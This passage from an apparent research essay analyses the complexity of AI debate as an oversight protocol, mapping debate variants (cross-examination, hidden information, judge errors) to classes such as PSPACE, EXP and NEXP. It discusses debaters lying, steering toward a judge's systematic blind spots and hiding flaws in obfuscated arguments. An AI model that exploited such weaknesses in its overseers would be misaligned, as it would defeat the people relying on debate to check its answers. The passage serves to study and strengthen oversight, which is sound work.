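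If the original claim is true, the yes-player can name the true midpoint every time. If it is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint the yes-player names, so the no-player can keep picking a false half until only a single false step remains. A hundred short messages can therefore settle a dispute about 2^100 steps.

The limit on the game's length matters. Checkers on an N × N board can last for exponentially many moves, and Fortnow reports that Robson proved in 1984 that deciding who wins is EXP-complete. Each position still fits in polynomial memory, but a depth-first search would have to track an exponentially long line of play.

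### Random opponents and spot checks

If both players see everything and the referee tosses no coins, one of them can force a win. The value of the game is then 0 or 1, and an estimate to within 0.4 is enough to tell which. Approximating the value this closely is therefore as hard as computing it exactly, unlike in one-shot games.

Several changes that seem to weaken the players or the referee also leave the class at PSPACE. Papadimitriou's "games against nature" replace the no-player with coin tosses. In the three-variable game, a coin now decides y, so a yes-player who sets x to 0 wins with probability 1/2, while one who sets x to 1 still wins for certain. The problem is to decide whether the yes-player can win with probability at least 1/2. A depth-first search can solve it by averaging over the random moves instead of taking the worst one. Papadimitriou proved that every problem in PSPACE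 can still be expressed as such a game, so a random opponent makes the yes-player's problem no easier in the worst case.

Babai and Moran's Arthur–Merlin games also require that the yes-player win with probability at least 2/3 if its claim is true and at most 1/3 if it is false. The path game does not meet this requirement when the no-player moves at random. If only one of the 2^100 steps is false, a no-player who picks halves by tossing coins finds it with probability 2^−100.

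Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, and then Shamir, got round the problem by turning logical formulas into polynomials. The idea is easiest to see in a dispute about how many assignments satisfy a formula. The formula in the example becomes

P(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(y + z − yz)(1 − yz),

which equals 1 if the three conditions hold and 0 if any of them fails. Exactly three assignments satisfy the formula, but suppose the yes-player claims that four do. The random player asks for the sum of P over all four settings of y and z, as a polynomial in x. The true answer is x + 1. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3, however, and the yes-player needs a total of 4, so it has to send something else, such as 2x + 1.

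The random player now sets x to a random number r from a range of about a billion, with all arithmetic done modulo a prime. The yes-player must defend the claim that the sum at x = r is 2r + 1. The true value is r + 1, so the claim is false unless r is 0. Two more rounds fix y and z in the same way, and the referee then computes P directly. A claim that was wrong at only one point of the original formula is now wrong almost everywhere, because two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points.

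Shamir extended the method to quantified formulas, replacing "for every" with a product and taking extra care to keep the degrees of the polynomials low. The result is IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs, in which a polynomial-time verifier who can toss coins questions a single all-powerful prover. This result also makes it hard to approximate the yes-player's best chance of winning a game against nature. For any problem in PSPACE, one can construct such a game that the yes-player wins with certainty if the answer is yes, and with exponentially small probability if the answer is no.

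The referee doesn't need to read the whole game. Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor studied probabilistically checkable debate systems, in which the players encode their moves so that a false move can be detected in many places. The referee tosses on the order of log n coins for an input of length n and reads a constant number of bits, however long the game was. The yes-player always wins if its claim is true, and the no-player wins with probability at least 2/3 if the claim is false. These systems also decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, even if the no-player moves at random.

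This has a consequence for formulas with three variables or negated variables in each bracketed condition. The yes-player now tries to satisfy as many conditions as it can, whatever the no-player does. Feigenbaum reports that even approximating the number it can guarantee to within some constant factor is PSPACE-hard. Because the referee flips so few coins, it has only polynomially many possible spot checks, and a small group of conditions can express each one. The yes-player can satisfy every condition if the claim is true, but if the claim is false, a constant fraction of the checks fail, and so does a constant fraction of the conditions.

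### Hidden cards and linear programs

Suppose the yes-player in the three-variable game has to set z without seeing y. It should still set x to 1, but it now wins only if z differs from y. This part of the game is Pennies, so its value is 1/2. Depth-first search no longer works, because the best z depends on how likely the no-player is to choose each y, and the no-player's best choice depends on how the yes-player chooses z.

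Koller and Megiddo (1992) found an algorithm that solves games with perfect recall in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, and they later developed a compact linear program with von Stengel to solve them. A small poker game shows how the linear program works. Each player puts one chip in the pot, and the dealer gives the bettor a card that is high or low with equal probability. The bettor either folds, losing its chip, or raises by one chip. If the bettor raises, the caller, who hasn't seen the card, either folds, losing its chip, or adds a chip to see the card. The bettor then wins two chips if the card is high and loses two if it is low.

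Let h be the probability that the bettor raises with a high card, and l the probability that it raises with a low one. Its average gain is (3h − l − 2)/2 against a caller who always calls, and h + l − 1 against one who always folds. The bettor wants the largest t that is no greater than either gain, which is a linear program with three unknowns, h, l and t. The solution is h = 1 and l = 1/3, so the bettor always raises with a high card, bluffs a third of the time with a low one, and gains a third of a chip on average.

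With 52 different cards, the bettor would have 2^52 (about 4.5 quadrillion) pure strategies, since it could raise or fold with each card. A linear program over pure strategies would need a probability for each of them, but this version needs only 52 probabilities.

If a player moves more than once, the chance that it makes a particular series of moves is a product of probabilities, and products aren't linear. The sequence-form linear program avoids this by treating each product as a single unknown, or weight. If the sequence "raise" has weight 0.6, then at each decision the player could face next, the weights of "raise, then raise again" and "raise, then stop" must add up to 0.6. These conditions are linear, and so is the average payoff against any fixed opponent. The number of weights is at most proportional to the size of the tree. The method depends on perfect recall, because a player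 who remembers its own moves can reach each decision point by only one sequence of those moves.

A referee's game has an exponentially large tree, so writing down and solving this program takes exponential time. The exact model is therefore in EXP, and it is also EXP-hard because one-shot circuit games are a special case.

### One round of private questions, or many

In the approximate model, one-shot games are only as hard as the promise version of S2P, because each side has a short list of strings that does nearly as well as its best strategy. Private questions make such lists exponentially long. In a one-round game, the referee tosses coins, sends each player a question that the other can't see, and receives an answer from each. If the questions are 1,000 bits long, a pure strategy is a table of 2^1000 answers, one for each possible question. No player could submit even one of these tables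 to a polynomial-time verifier, let alone a list of a few thousand.

Feige and Kilian proved that these one-round games decide exactly PSPACE. Their algorithm guesses the entries of an exponentially large strategy table and reads each one only once. Gutoski (2010), in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*, calls this algorithm a complicated and highly specialised precursor of the multiplicative-weights method, which Freund and Schapire use for repeated play. Gutoski applies that method to all the questions at once.

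In a game with one player on each side, one player keeps a separate set of weights on answers for each possible question, and the other plays a best response in every simulated round. The error bound for each question depends on the number of possible answers to it, not on the far larger number of complete tables. If the answers are 1,000 bits long, about 152,000 simulated rounds bring the error down to 0.1, the same number as for a one-shot game with 2^1000 rows.

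The computer can't store the tables, but it can recalculate any entry when needed from the previous rounds' entries, which it recalculates in the same way. This takes an immense amount of time, but polynomial memory is enough because the chain of unfinished calculations is never longer than the number of simulated rounds.

Feige and Kilian proved that the approximate model decides all of EXP when it allows polynomially many rounds of private questions. Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the values of these games to within 0.1, even if P equals NP, although that would make it feasible to estimate the values of one-shot games.

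Gutoski's method seems to work only for a single round, because it isn't clear how to keep the errors small when later questions depend on earlier answers. Extending it to polynomially many rounds would prove that PSPACE equals EXP. In the 2013 revision of the paper, Gutoski lists games with any constant number of messages, three or more, as an open problem.

The secrecy of the questions is essential. *Parallel approximation of min-max problems* (Gutoski and Wu, 2010) considers a referee that sends only random bits and tosses no other coins. Random bits sent to one player can't depend on what the other has said, so the referee can finish its conversation with the yes-player before it starts talking to the no-player. The paper gives a polynomial-memory algorithm for every game with this order of play, including those in which the no-player's questions depend on the yes-player's answers. Games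 with public coins can therefore decide only the problems in PSPACE, however many rounds they have. With a single prover, by contrast, hiding the coins doesn't change the class.

### Cross-examining a player who forgets

A referee can verify more when a player forgets. Suppose the yes-player claims that patterned tiles can cover a floor of 2^k × 2^k squares so that all neighbouring tiles match. The referee asks which tile goes on one square, and then asks about either the same square or a neighbouring one. A player who remembers its first answer can choose a second answer to fit. A player who has forgotten both the first question and its answer has to rely on a plan for the entire floor, and the referee can test that plan with questions only 2k bits long.

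Deciding whether such a tiling exists is NEXP-complete. In this simple version, a flawed plan may fail on only one pair of squares out of exponentially many, which is enough for the exact model but not for the approximate one. The approximate result uses polynomials to spread the flaws, as in the proof that IP = PSPACE. This result comes from the study of provers who cooperate but can't talk to each other. The referee can interview them as if they were one forgetful player. According to *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015), two such provers and one round of questions are enough for all of NEXP.

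These games are also no harder than NEXP, because an exponential-time machine can guess a strategy for the forgetful player and check it. If the opponent has perfect recall, its play affects the payoff only through exponentially many sequence weights, so a mixture of exponentially many plans can do as well as any other, even one over doubly exponentially many. Each plan is exponentially long, so the guess has exponential length. The machine checks it by working backwards through the tree to find the opponent's best response. If the no-player forgets instead, the same argument with the roles reversed gives coNEXP.

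Feigenbaum stresses that the players must be able to use mixed strategies, which means choosing a complete plan at random before play starts. For a forgetful player, this differs from tossing a coin at each move. Suppose the referee asks the yes-player twice for "heads" or "tails", and the no-player guesses the answer. The yes-player wins if its two answers agree and the guess is wrong. If it picks "always heads" or "always tails" at random in advance, it wins half the time. If it tosses a fresh coin for each answer, it can guarantee winning only a quarter of the time, because its answers disagree half the time. Koller and Megiddo found that the best strategy that randomizes at each move may even require irrational probabilities.

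### Two sides that forget, and competing teams

If both players forget, the check also becomes difficult, because finding the opponent's best response requires searching through exponentially long plans. Gutoski reports that Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor placed these games between EXP with an NP oracle and the second level of the exponential hierarchy, a scaled-up version of the polynomial hierarchy. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, list the corresponding problem for a game written out as a tree as complete for polynomial time with an NP oracle. Writing out the tree of a succinct game takes exponential time, so the problem for succinct games is in EXP with an NP oracle, which matches the lower bound.

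The complexity rises again if the teams have to use deterministic plans. *Competition Adds Complexity* (Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2007) studies games in which every member of a team remembers its own observations but can't see its teammates'. The problem is to decide whether one team has a set of plans that gives each of its members a positive expected reward, whatever the other team does. Bernstein and colleagues had shown that this is NEXP-complete when there is no opposing team. With two competing teams, it is complete for NEXP with an NP oracle. An exponential-time machine can guess the first team's plans, build the exponentially large game that remains, and use the oracle to check whether the other team has a successful reply.

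Goldsmith and Mundhenk prove hardness using a tiling contest between two teams. The first team has to tile a square floor of exponential size so that the second team can't tile another floor starting from the first floor's last row. Each team's two members are asked about the same square or about neighbouring squares, without being told which. Matching answers earn a reward of 1, and a mismatch earns −2^(2k+2) on a floor 2^k squares wide. A single flaw in the plan therefore makes the expected reward negative, however rarely the questions reveal it.

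The difficulty comes from plans that depend on a long history of observations. Goldsmith and Mundhenk show that the cooperative problem is only NP-complete if each member has to make the same move whenever it gets the same observation, because the plans are then short enough to write down.

Li and colleagues find that banning randomisation raises the complexity even when neither side forgets. In one of their games, chance picks a square of an exponentially large floor and shows it to the yes-player, who places a tile on it. The no-player sees neither the square nor the tile. It names two neighbouring squares and a tile for each, chosen so that the tiles clash, and the yes-player loses half a point if its own square and tile match either of the two. If the yes-player's plan is a proper tiling, at most one of the named tiles can match the plan, but if the plan contains a clash, the no-player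 can name it and match both, which doubles the yes-player's expected loss. A yes-player who chose at random among several flawed plans could keep the no-player from knowing which clash to name. Deciding how much the yes-player can guarantee with a deterministic plan is NEXP-complete, compared with EXP when both players can randomise.

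## Which hardness theorem fits which oversight protocol?

To apply a theorem about games to a debate between language models, one has to match each part of the debate to a part of the game. The question is the input. The judge model is the payoff circuit, since it takes a question and a transcript and returns a winner. The moves are strings of tokens, so the vocabulary and the length limit determine how many moves there are. The protocol's rules about who speaks when and who sees what determine which class of games the debate belongs to.

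The difficulty of a debate depends on all of these parts. For example, if the judge always sided with whoever wrote more, optimal play would be easy to find under any rules, and the debate would be worthless.

### The debate game and Theorem 1

Formally, the debate game of Irving and colleagues starts with a question q. Two agents, Alice and Bob, state answers a₀ and a₁, which may be the same, and then alternate statements s₀, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁ before the judge picks a winner. For the theory, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm H and put no limit on the agents' computing power. The problems that a debate can settle then depend on the number of statements:

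| Statements | The answer is yes if … | Class | Analogous training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H accepts q | P | Supervised learning |
| 1 | there is an x such that H accepts (q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| 2 | there is an x such that, for every y, H accepts (q, x, y) | Σ2P | Two-round games |
| n, a fixed number | the same with n alternating conditions | ΣnP | n-round games |
| Polynomially many | the same, with more conditions for longer questions | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

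ΣnP is the level of the polynomial hierarchy with n alternating "there is" and "for every" conditions, starting with "there is". The last row is their Theorem 1, which says that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements solves the problem. The proof uses a textbook theorem, which gives a polynomial-time judge H and a polynomial n such that the answer to a question q is yes exactly when there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂, and so on for n values, for which H accepts. Alice chooses the "there is" values and Bob chooses the "for every" values, so Alice can force a win exactly when the answer is yes.

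One of their examples is a debate about how many primes lie below a large number. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She also has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts have to add up to 26, so at least one is wrong. If Alice claims 15 primes up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100, Bob challenges the 11. They keep halving the disputed range until Alice has to claim that a single number, such as 91, is prime, and the judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13. For numbers up to 2^100, this takes about 100 rounds, and the judge only checks sums and tests one number.

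Irving and colleagues present Theorem 1 as evidence of how much a debate can settle, but it is also a hardness result. If fast programs could play both sides optimally before the judge H, we could have them debate each other, run H on the transcript and get the answer, so P would equal PSPACE. Even if the programs were only nearly optimal, so that neither could gain more than 0.1 by deviating, the correct side would win at least 90 per cent of the time, and repeating the debate a few times would settle the question. This argument concerns playing the game, so it applies even to debaters who never write down their strategies.

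Long training in advance doesn't remove the obstacle. Once training ends, the debaters are fixed circuits for questions up to a certain length. If polynomial-size circuits could play nearly optimally at every length, PSPACE would be contained in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which most theorists think unlikely.

Irving and colleagues caution that "these complexity class arguments are analogies only", and they don't expect practical machine learning to achieve all of PSPACE. They also hope that self-play can find approximate equilibria, though they know of no theory that explains why it should. They say it might fail if both agents learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, so that one can go back to lying and win for a while. The theorem doesn't rule out their hope, because it concerns the hardest questions of each length, and they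 are hoping for success on the questions that come up in training.

The guarantee in Theorem 1 also depends on optimal play. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a post that catalogues such results for several oversight schemes, points out that debate reaches only NP if the judge must verify each answer without assuming optimal play.

### One judge for questions of every length

Hardness is a property of a family of increasingly long questions. No single yes-or-no question is hard in this sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly. The theorems therefore apply to a trainer's debates only if the questions can get longer while the judge stays the same.

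Theorem 1 allows a different judge for each problem, but a single judge is enough. Suppose the question is a quantified formula like the one in the previous section, with three variables in each bracket, and the debaters announce the variables' values. The judge uses the transcript to check that each bracket has at least one variable with the value it requires. Deciding who wins under optimal play is PSPACE-complete, so one can translate any other PSPACE problem into this form before the debate begins. Every judge that can reliably check a formula against a transcript therefore defines a PSPACE-hard family of debates. Improving the judge in other ways doesn't make the family easier, because it still includes the formula questions.

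People disagree about whether asymptotic results matter for real machines. In the discussion under *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, one commenter argues that if physical machines can't solve problems outside P, nobody can build debaters that play at equilibrium, so safety arguments about equilibrium don't apply to the debaters people do build. Another replies that complexity classes limit how fast the required time or memory grows with the size of the problem, whereas people have fixed resources. A person can solve any satisfiability problem with fewer than ten conditions, even though the general problem is NP-complete. Multiplication is in P, but a person can't multiply a trillion numbers.

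The reply is correct about small questions, but a question can look hard without being very long. At about a dozen tokens per bracket, a formula with 1,000 variables and 4,000 brackets takes up about 48,000 tokens, the length of a short book, and has 2^1000 possible final positions. Unless P = PSPACE, the theorems rule out a fast method that works at every size, but no theorem rules out a shortcut for formulas of exactly this size.

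### What a transformer can check

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass their whole input through a fixed number of layers. A transformer can answer in one pass, or it can first generate intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, and use it as further input.

The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC0, the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can solve using AND, OR and NOT gates, plus threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. Checking the brackets is in TC0 because a few layers of gates can look up the announced values, combine the three in each bracket and then combine all the brackets, however long the formula is. The results therefore give no reason to think that a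 one-pass judge is too weak for PSPACE-hardness, although they don't show that any particular trained model can check thousands of brackets without error.

Formulas with nested brackets are harder to evaluate. Evaluating them is complete for NC1, the class of problems solvable by polynomial-size circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length, and most theorists believe that NC1 is larger than TC0. Transformers can solve such problems if they reason in writing. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) cites proofs that a number of reasoning steps proportional to the input length is enough for an NC1-complete problem, and that two-layer transformers with polynomially many steps can express any polynomial-size circuit. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits Merrill and Sabharwal with showing that, with polynomially many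 steps, models whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length solve exactly the problems in P. A judge model that reasons in writing can therefore have all the power that Theorem 1 assumes for H.

These proofs let the input grow without limit, but a real model has a fixed context window, the number of tokens it can take in at once. *Position* (2026), a paper about what such proofs establish, distinguishes a single system that handles inputs of every length from a family of systems scaled up as the inputs grow. A real model on its own is neither, since its window is fixed. It relies on context management, software that decides which parts of a long history the model sees. A judge that had to read everything at once in a fixed window would face only finitely many transcripts, so the theorems about growing families would not apply to it.

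*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that a transformer of fixed size can decide exactly the problems solvable with memory proportional to its context window, provided that the window is at least as long as the input and the number of reasoning steps is unlimited. A judge whose window grows polynomially with the question could therefore settle any question in PSPACE without debaters, but it might need exponentially many steps. In a debate, the judge avoids working through them all by relying on the debaters to find the step that matters.

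### Judges who read only a little

A judge's short window matters less if the debaters can direct the judge to the part that needs checking. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements before a human who can follow only three at a time, and note that debate can still, in theory, solve any problem in PSPACE. The path game in the previous section works this way, since the referee only has to check the last step.

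Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little a judge needs to read. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit that would judge the transcript. Bob then names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's name, its claimed value and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit with m gates, that is log₂ m + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a million gates. They prove that the problems decidable by debates in which the judge reads on the order of log n bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with the help of a polynomial-length string that depends only on the length of the question.

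The judge can't do much better than this. Each bit it reads can send it to one of two places next, so a judge that reads k bits can reach at most 2^k places, and it must read at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on all n bits of the question. Tossing coins saves the judge at most three bits if it may err a third of the time. Debate systems in which the referee reads only a constant number of bits exclude the bits of the question itself from that count. A window of a few dozen symbols is therefore enough for questions of any practical length, as long as the judge can fetch whatever the debaters point to, but a short window alone does not make optimal play easier to find.

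The debaters do need to be able to make claims about intermediate results. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a simpler game in which debaters can only reveal individual facts about the world, and the judge will consider at most N facts from each side. The paper proves that the debate leads to the true answer if the question depends on at most N facts, because either debater can then reveal all of them. But suppose the question is whether an odd number of 1,000 random bits are 1s, and each debater can reveal 100 of them. After seeing 200 bits, the judge still considers both answers equally likely. Optimal play is easy to find in this game, because it makes no difference which bits the debaters reveal. If Alice could also make claims about parts of the list, such as "the first 500 bits contain an odd number of 1s", Bob could keep challenging a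 half she had described falsely, and after ten rounds the judge would have to check only one bit.

### Errors and noise

Random mistakes by the judge narrow the gap between winning and losing positions but don't eliminate it. If the judge picks the wrong winner 10 per cent of the time, regardless of the transcript, a debater with a winning strategy wins 90 per cent of the time and a debater without one wins 10 per cent. Estimating the value to within 0.3 is still enough to distinguish the two cases, so it remains PSPACE-hard.

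Systematic mistakes are more damaging because the debaters can steer towards them. Suppose the judge always favours Alice when her first ten variables have one particular pattern of values. Only one in 1,024 assignments has this pattern, but Alice can produce it in every debate. Optimal play is then trivial for her, and the verdict carries no information.

Irving and colleagues saw a milder version of this in an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debates, one search program argued for the true digit and another for a false one. Both committed to their digits in advance, then took turns revealing pixels. The honest side won 88.9 per cent of the time. The successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, such as passing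 off a 5 as an 8, while the judge's errors on random pixels were more spread out.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a protocol for a human who answers at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, when nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may choose a rule that rejects up to a fraction ε of the possible questions to the human, and may then replace the human's answers to those questions with any others. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for the claim survives errors on any set of questions up to that fraction.

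The protocol depends on how one measures the fraction. People might be wrong about very few of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could concentrate on strange ones that people usually get wrong. A commenter raises the opposite concern, that Bob can defeat a true claim by rejecting all the questions relevant to it if they make up a tiny share of the total. Bob's rule covers exponentially many questions, so Bob can't state it in a message. The post suggests freezing a copy of Bob and asking it about one question at a time, resetting its memory after each one. This changes the type of game, so the theorems about forgetful players apply instead of those about perfect information.

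Repeated halving works when each step of a process follows from the one before, but not when the steps are random. Alice could claim that a hundred tosses of a fair coin all came up heads, and Bob would have no single toss to challenge, because heads is a plausible result for each. Fixing the random numbers in advance as part of the question restores the match with PSPACE, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real agents could learn to play the resulting game, especially if the process is chaotic.

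### A judge with a circuit and a judge with a mind of their own

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) defines the human-judgement oracle, which stands in for a person, as a black-box function that takes an n-bit question and returns 0 or 1. Both the debaters and the algorithm that runs the debate can query it.

Hardness results carry over from circuits to oracles. Anyone who has a circuit can use it to answer queries, so a fast method that worked with queries alone would also work for every circuit. A game that is hard to solve when the judge's weights are available is therefore at least as hard when the judge is a person, who can only be queried.

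The reverse does not hold. Suppose a person would object to exactly one of a million passages, and nothing else distinguishes it. Any method that can only ask about one passage at a time needs about 500,000 questions on average. This is true whether or not P equals NP, because the bound comes only from counting questions. If a circuit represented the person's judgement, studying its gates might reveal the passage, and a fast algorithm for NP problems would find it.

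Li, Xun and colleagues prove a query lower bound for debate. They consider arguments that repeatedly split a claim into sub-claims, to a depth of d. The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, measures how easily a few false sub-claims can overturn the conclusion drawn from them. Any protocol that can only query human judgement needs on the order of ρ^d queries to have a reasonable chance of finding a flawed sub-claim. For ρ = 4 and d = 10, that is about a million. They stress that the bound depends on treating the human as a black box, as all earlier theory of debate did. If a trained model does the judging and its weights are available, the bound no longer applies, but that doesn't mean anyone knows how to use the weights to search faster.

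Results about what a debate can settle also depend on the type of access. The proof of Theorem 1 treats the judge as a black box, so it also holds when the judge is a person. The proof that a random opponent is enough for PSPACE does not extend to a human judge, because it evaluates the judge's formula at numbers other than 0 and 1. A person can use yes-or-no facts to say whether a traveller's passport will arrive in time, but can't answer if one of those facts has the value 7. If the judge is a random black box, two competing debaters can still settle every problem in PSPACE, but a single prover who faces random questions cannot.

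### Protocols and their theorems

The table matches variants of debate to the results in the previous two sections. In every row except the last, the debaters have unlimited computing power. "Estimated value" refers to the approximate model, with its gap between 1/3 and 2/3.

| Protocol | Exact value | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Public debate, number of turns grows with the question | PSPACE | PSPACE |
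| Public debate, fixed number n of turns | ΣnP | ΣnP |
| One statement each, made simultaneously | EXP | S2P (promise version) |
| Simultaneous statements, revealed after each of many rounds | EXP | PSPACE |
| Judge questions each debater privately, one round | EXP | PSPACE |
| Judge questions each debater privately, many rounds | EXP | EXP |
| Private questions to separate copies of one debater | NEXP or coNEXP | NEXP or coNEXP |
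| Private questions to separate copies of both debaters | At least EXP with an NP oracle | At least EXP with an NP oracle |
| Debaters of limited capacity | No matching theorem | No matching theorem |

Public debates with a fixed number of turns have the weakest guarantee of hardness. If P equalled NP, the whole polynomial hierarchy would collapse to P, and optimal play in a six-turn debate would be computable in polynomial time. Debates whose number of turns grows with the length of the question could still be hard, because P might still differ from PSPACE.

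Irving and colleagues suggest simultaneous statements to remove any advantage from speaking first or last, though they warn that the game may become noisier or harder to learn. Computing the game's exact value becomes harder, since even one simultaneous exchange is EXP-complete, but estimating it does not. With a single exchange, the estimation problem falls from Σ2P to S2P, which lies inside Σ2P. With many rounds, it stays in PSPACE, because each round has nearly optimal mixed strategies short enough to search through one at a time. For ten rounds of 1,000-bit statements and a total error of 0.1, each round can contribute an error of 0.01, so each mixed strategy can be written as a list of about 3.5 million statements. A computer can work backwards from the last round and reuse its memory for each list, just as depth-first search does for single moves.

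Kovařík and Carey combine the two forms. Their debaters choose answers simultaneously and then argue in turn, with every argument public. Because the argument stage has perfect information, each pair of answers has a definite value, and these values form the payoff table for the choice of answers. Kovařík and Carey conclude that such games can be solved with simpler techniques than games in general. That is true when difficulty is measured against the size of the table and the game tree, but if the answers are long documents, the table is exponentially large in their length and computing a single entry can be PSPACE-hard.

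If the rules also treat the debaters alike, the value of the whole game is always zero, so there is no use in computing it. The hard part is finding optimal strategies. One way to make a game symmetric is to have the debaters play it twice, swapping roles. A strategy for this double game contains a strategy for each role, and an optimal one plays both roles optimally. Finding it is therefore at least as hard as finding optimal strategies for the original game.

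### Questioning copies of a debater

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes cross-examination, a proposal by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano. At any point, a debater can erase its opponent's memory of the current debate, ask it to commit to whether a proposition is true, and bring the answer back into the main debate. Suppose Alice argues that a tenant gave notice in time, but counts a "month" as 30 days in one step and as a calendar month in another. Bob can ask copies of Alice that haven't seen the later exchange what "month" means. If the copies answer consistently, Bob attacks the step that fails under that definition, and if they don't, he shows the judge the contradiction.

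*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines a formal protocol in which both debaters and the verifier can question independent copies of either debater, and the copies can't communicate. With a language model, this only requires running the model again without the earlier messages.

Barnes and Christiano claim, and the Google DeepMind paper repeats, that cross-examination replaces PSPACE with NEXP. The theorem about forgetful players supports this, because Alice's copies have to answer from one plan for an exponentially large object, such as the tiled floor in the previous section, and Bob can look for two answers that contradict each other. But NEXP can only be a lower bound here, which is how *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* treats all its classes. Both debaters face the same questioning, so if such debates can settle a problem, they can also settle it with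 "yes" and "no" swapped. They therefore also cover coNEXP, which nobody has proved equal to NEXP, so the row for copies of both debaters is the better match.

The theorem assumes that a player can choose a whole plan at random before the game, which all its copies then follow. Copies of a language model that sample their words independently don't meet this condition, and may contradict each other even when each answer would be acceptable alone. Giving the copies the same random seed would fix this. The theorem also doesn't cover every protocol called "cross-examination". Brown-Cohen and colleagues use that name for a protocol in which Alice writes out a computation and Bob points to an error. Both debaters see everything in that protocol, so it stays within PSPACE.

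The debaters' computing power also matters. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* uses questions to copies in debates about polynomial-time computations. Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob points to a supposed mistake, and the verifier checks only that location, with a constant number of queries to the human. The copies reduce the work of checking in these debates but don't extend debate to NEXP.

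### Debaters who can't work everything out

Irving and colleagues mention in a footnote that a model of limited capacity can make a perfect-information game act like an imperfect-information one. For example, suppose Alice and Bob play matching pennies. Alice secretly picks heads or tails, encodes her choice in the factors of a very large number and announces the number. Bob guesses, and Alice then reveals the factors. Bob has seen every move, so with unlimited computing power he could factor the number and always win. If he can't factor it, her choice is effectively hidden from him, and he wins half the time.

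The theorems for hidden information don't transfer directly to such games, because they also assume players with unlimited computing power. They do apply when the debaters start with different information, which Kovařík and Carey list as one of the extensions of their model. Suppose each debater receives some private facts and the rest of the debate is public. Solving the game is then PSPACE-hard, because the private facts may be irrelevant, and it is in EXP, because both debaters remember everything.

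Irving and colleagues suggest reducing hidden information between debaters of limited capacity by giving each one access to the other's activations, the internal numbers its network computed at earlier steps. In the coin game, Bob could then find Alice's choice without factoring anything. They expect this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, if not to refute. This access helps much less with an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate, because Alice's activations can't reveal a location she never worked out.

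## If equilibrium play were easy to compute, what could debate still decide?

Almost all the theorems in the previous section assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Suppose instead that the side with the correct answer wins at equilibrium and that both equilibrium strategies are ordinary polynomial-time programs. Then the debate can settle only questions that a polynomial-time program could answer without it.

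### Running both sides yourself

The previous section showed that the debates in Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper are hard to play, because anyone with fast programs for both sides could get the right verdict by running them against each other. If the players use randomness and the correct side wins only 60 per cent of the time, the majority verdict of about 230 runs is right at least 99 per cent of the time.

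This simulation argument doesn't depend on who speaks when or who sees what, so it covers every possible protocol. Any question that feasible debaters can settle lies in P relative to the human-judgement oracle, which means that a polynomial-time program could answer it if it could also question the human. (With coin tosses, the class is BPP, the randomised counterpart of P.) Unless PSPACE equals P or BPP, no set of rules lets feasible debaters settle every problem in PSPACE, assuming that the human can't solve such problems unaided. A designer therefore can't start with a protocol that decides PSPACE and look for a clever way to make its equilibrium easy to play.

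The same limit applies to proofs with a single prover. Goldreich's survey *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* points out that if the honest prover runs in polynomial time, the system can handle only problems in BPP, which a polynomial-time verifier could solve alone. Theorists still study these systems because the verifier can do far less work than the prover. If solving a problem takes n³ steps and checking a proof takes about n, then for a million-bit input the prover needs 10^18 steps and the verifier about a million.

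Human time is the scarce resource in debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* treats the debaters' queries to the human-judgement oracle as predictions of what a person would say, based on what the models learned in training. Only the judge's queries go to a real person. Someone simulating a debate can either use the predictions, which take no human time but may be wrong, or ask a person every time. If the computation includes a million judgements that take a minute each, asking a person would take more than eight years of full-time work. A debate that narrows the dispute to one judgement takes a minute of human time. Feasible debate can therefore save human judgement, but it can't enlarge the class of questions that people could answer with unlimited patience.

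### Thirty-three bits for a billion gates

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the judge's work separately from the debaters'. Their measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits of the question and transcript that a judge must read to reach the correct verdict under optimal play. For a function computed by a circuit with s gates, cross-examination (the gate-checking step from the previous section) keeps this number to at most log₂ s + 3.

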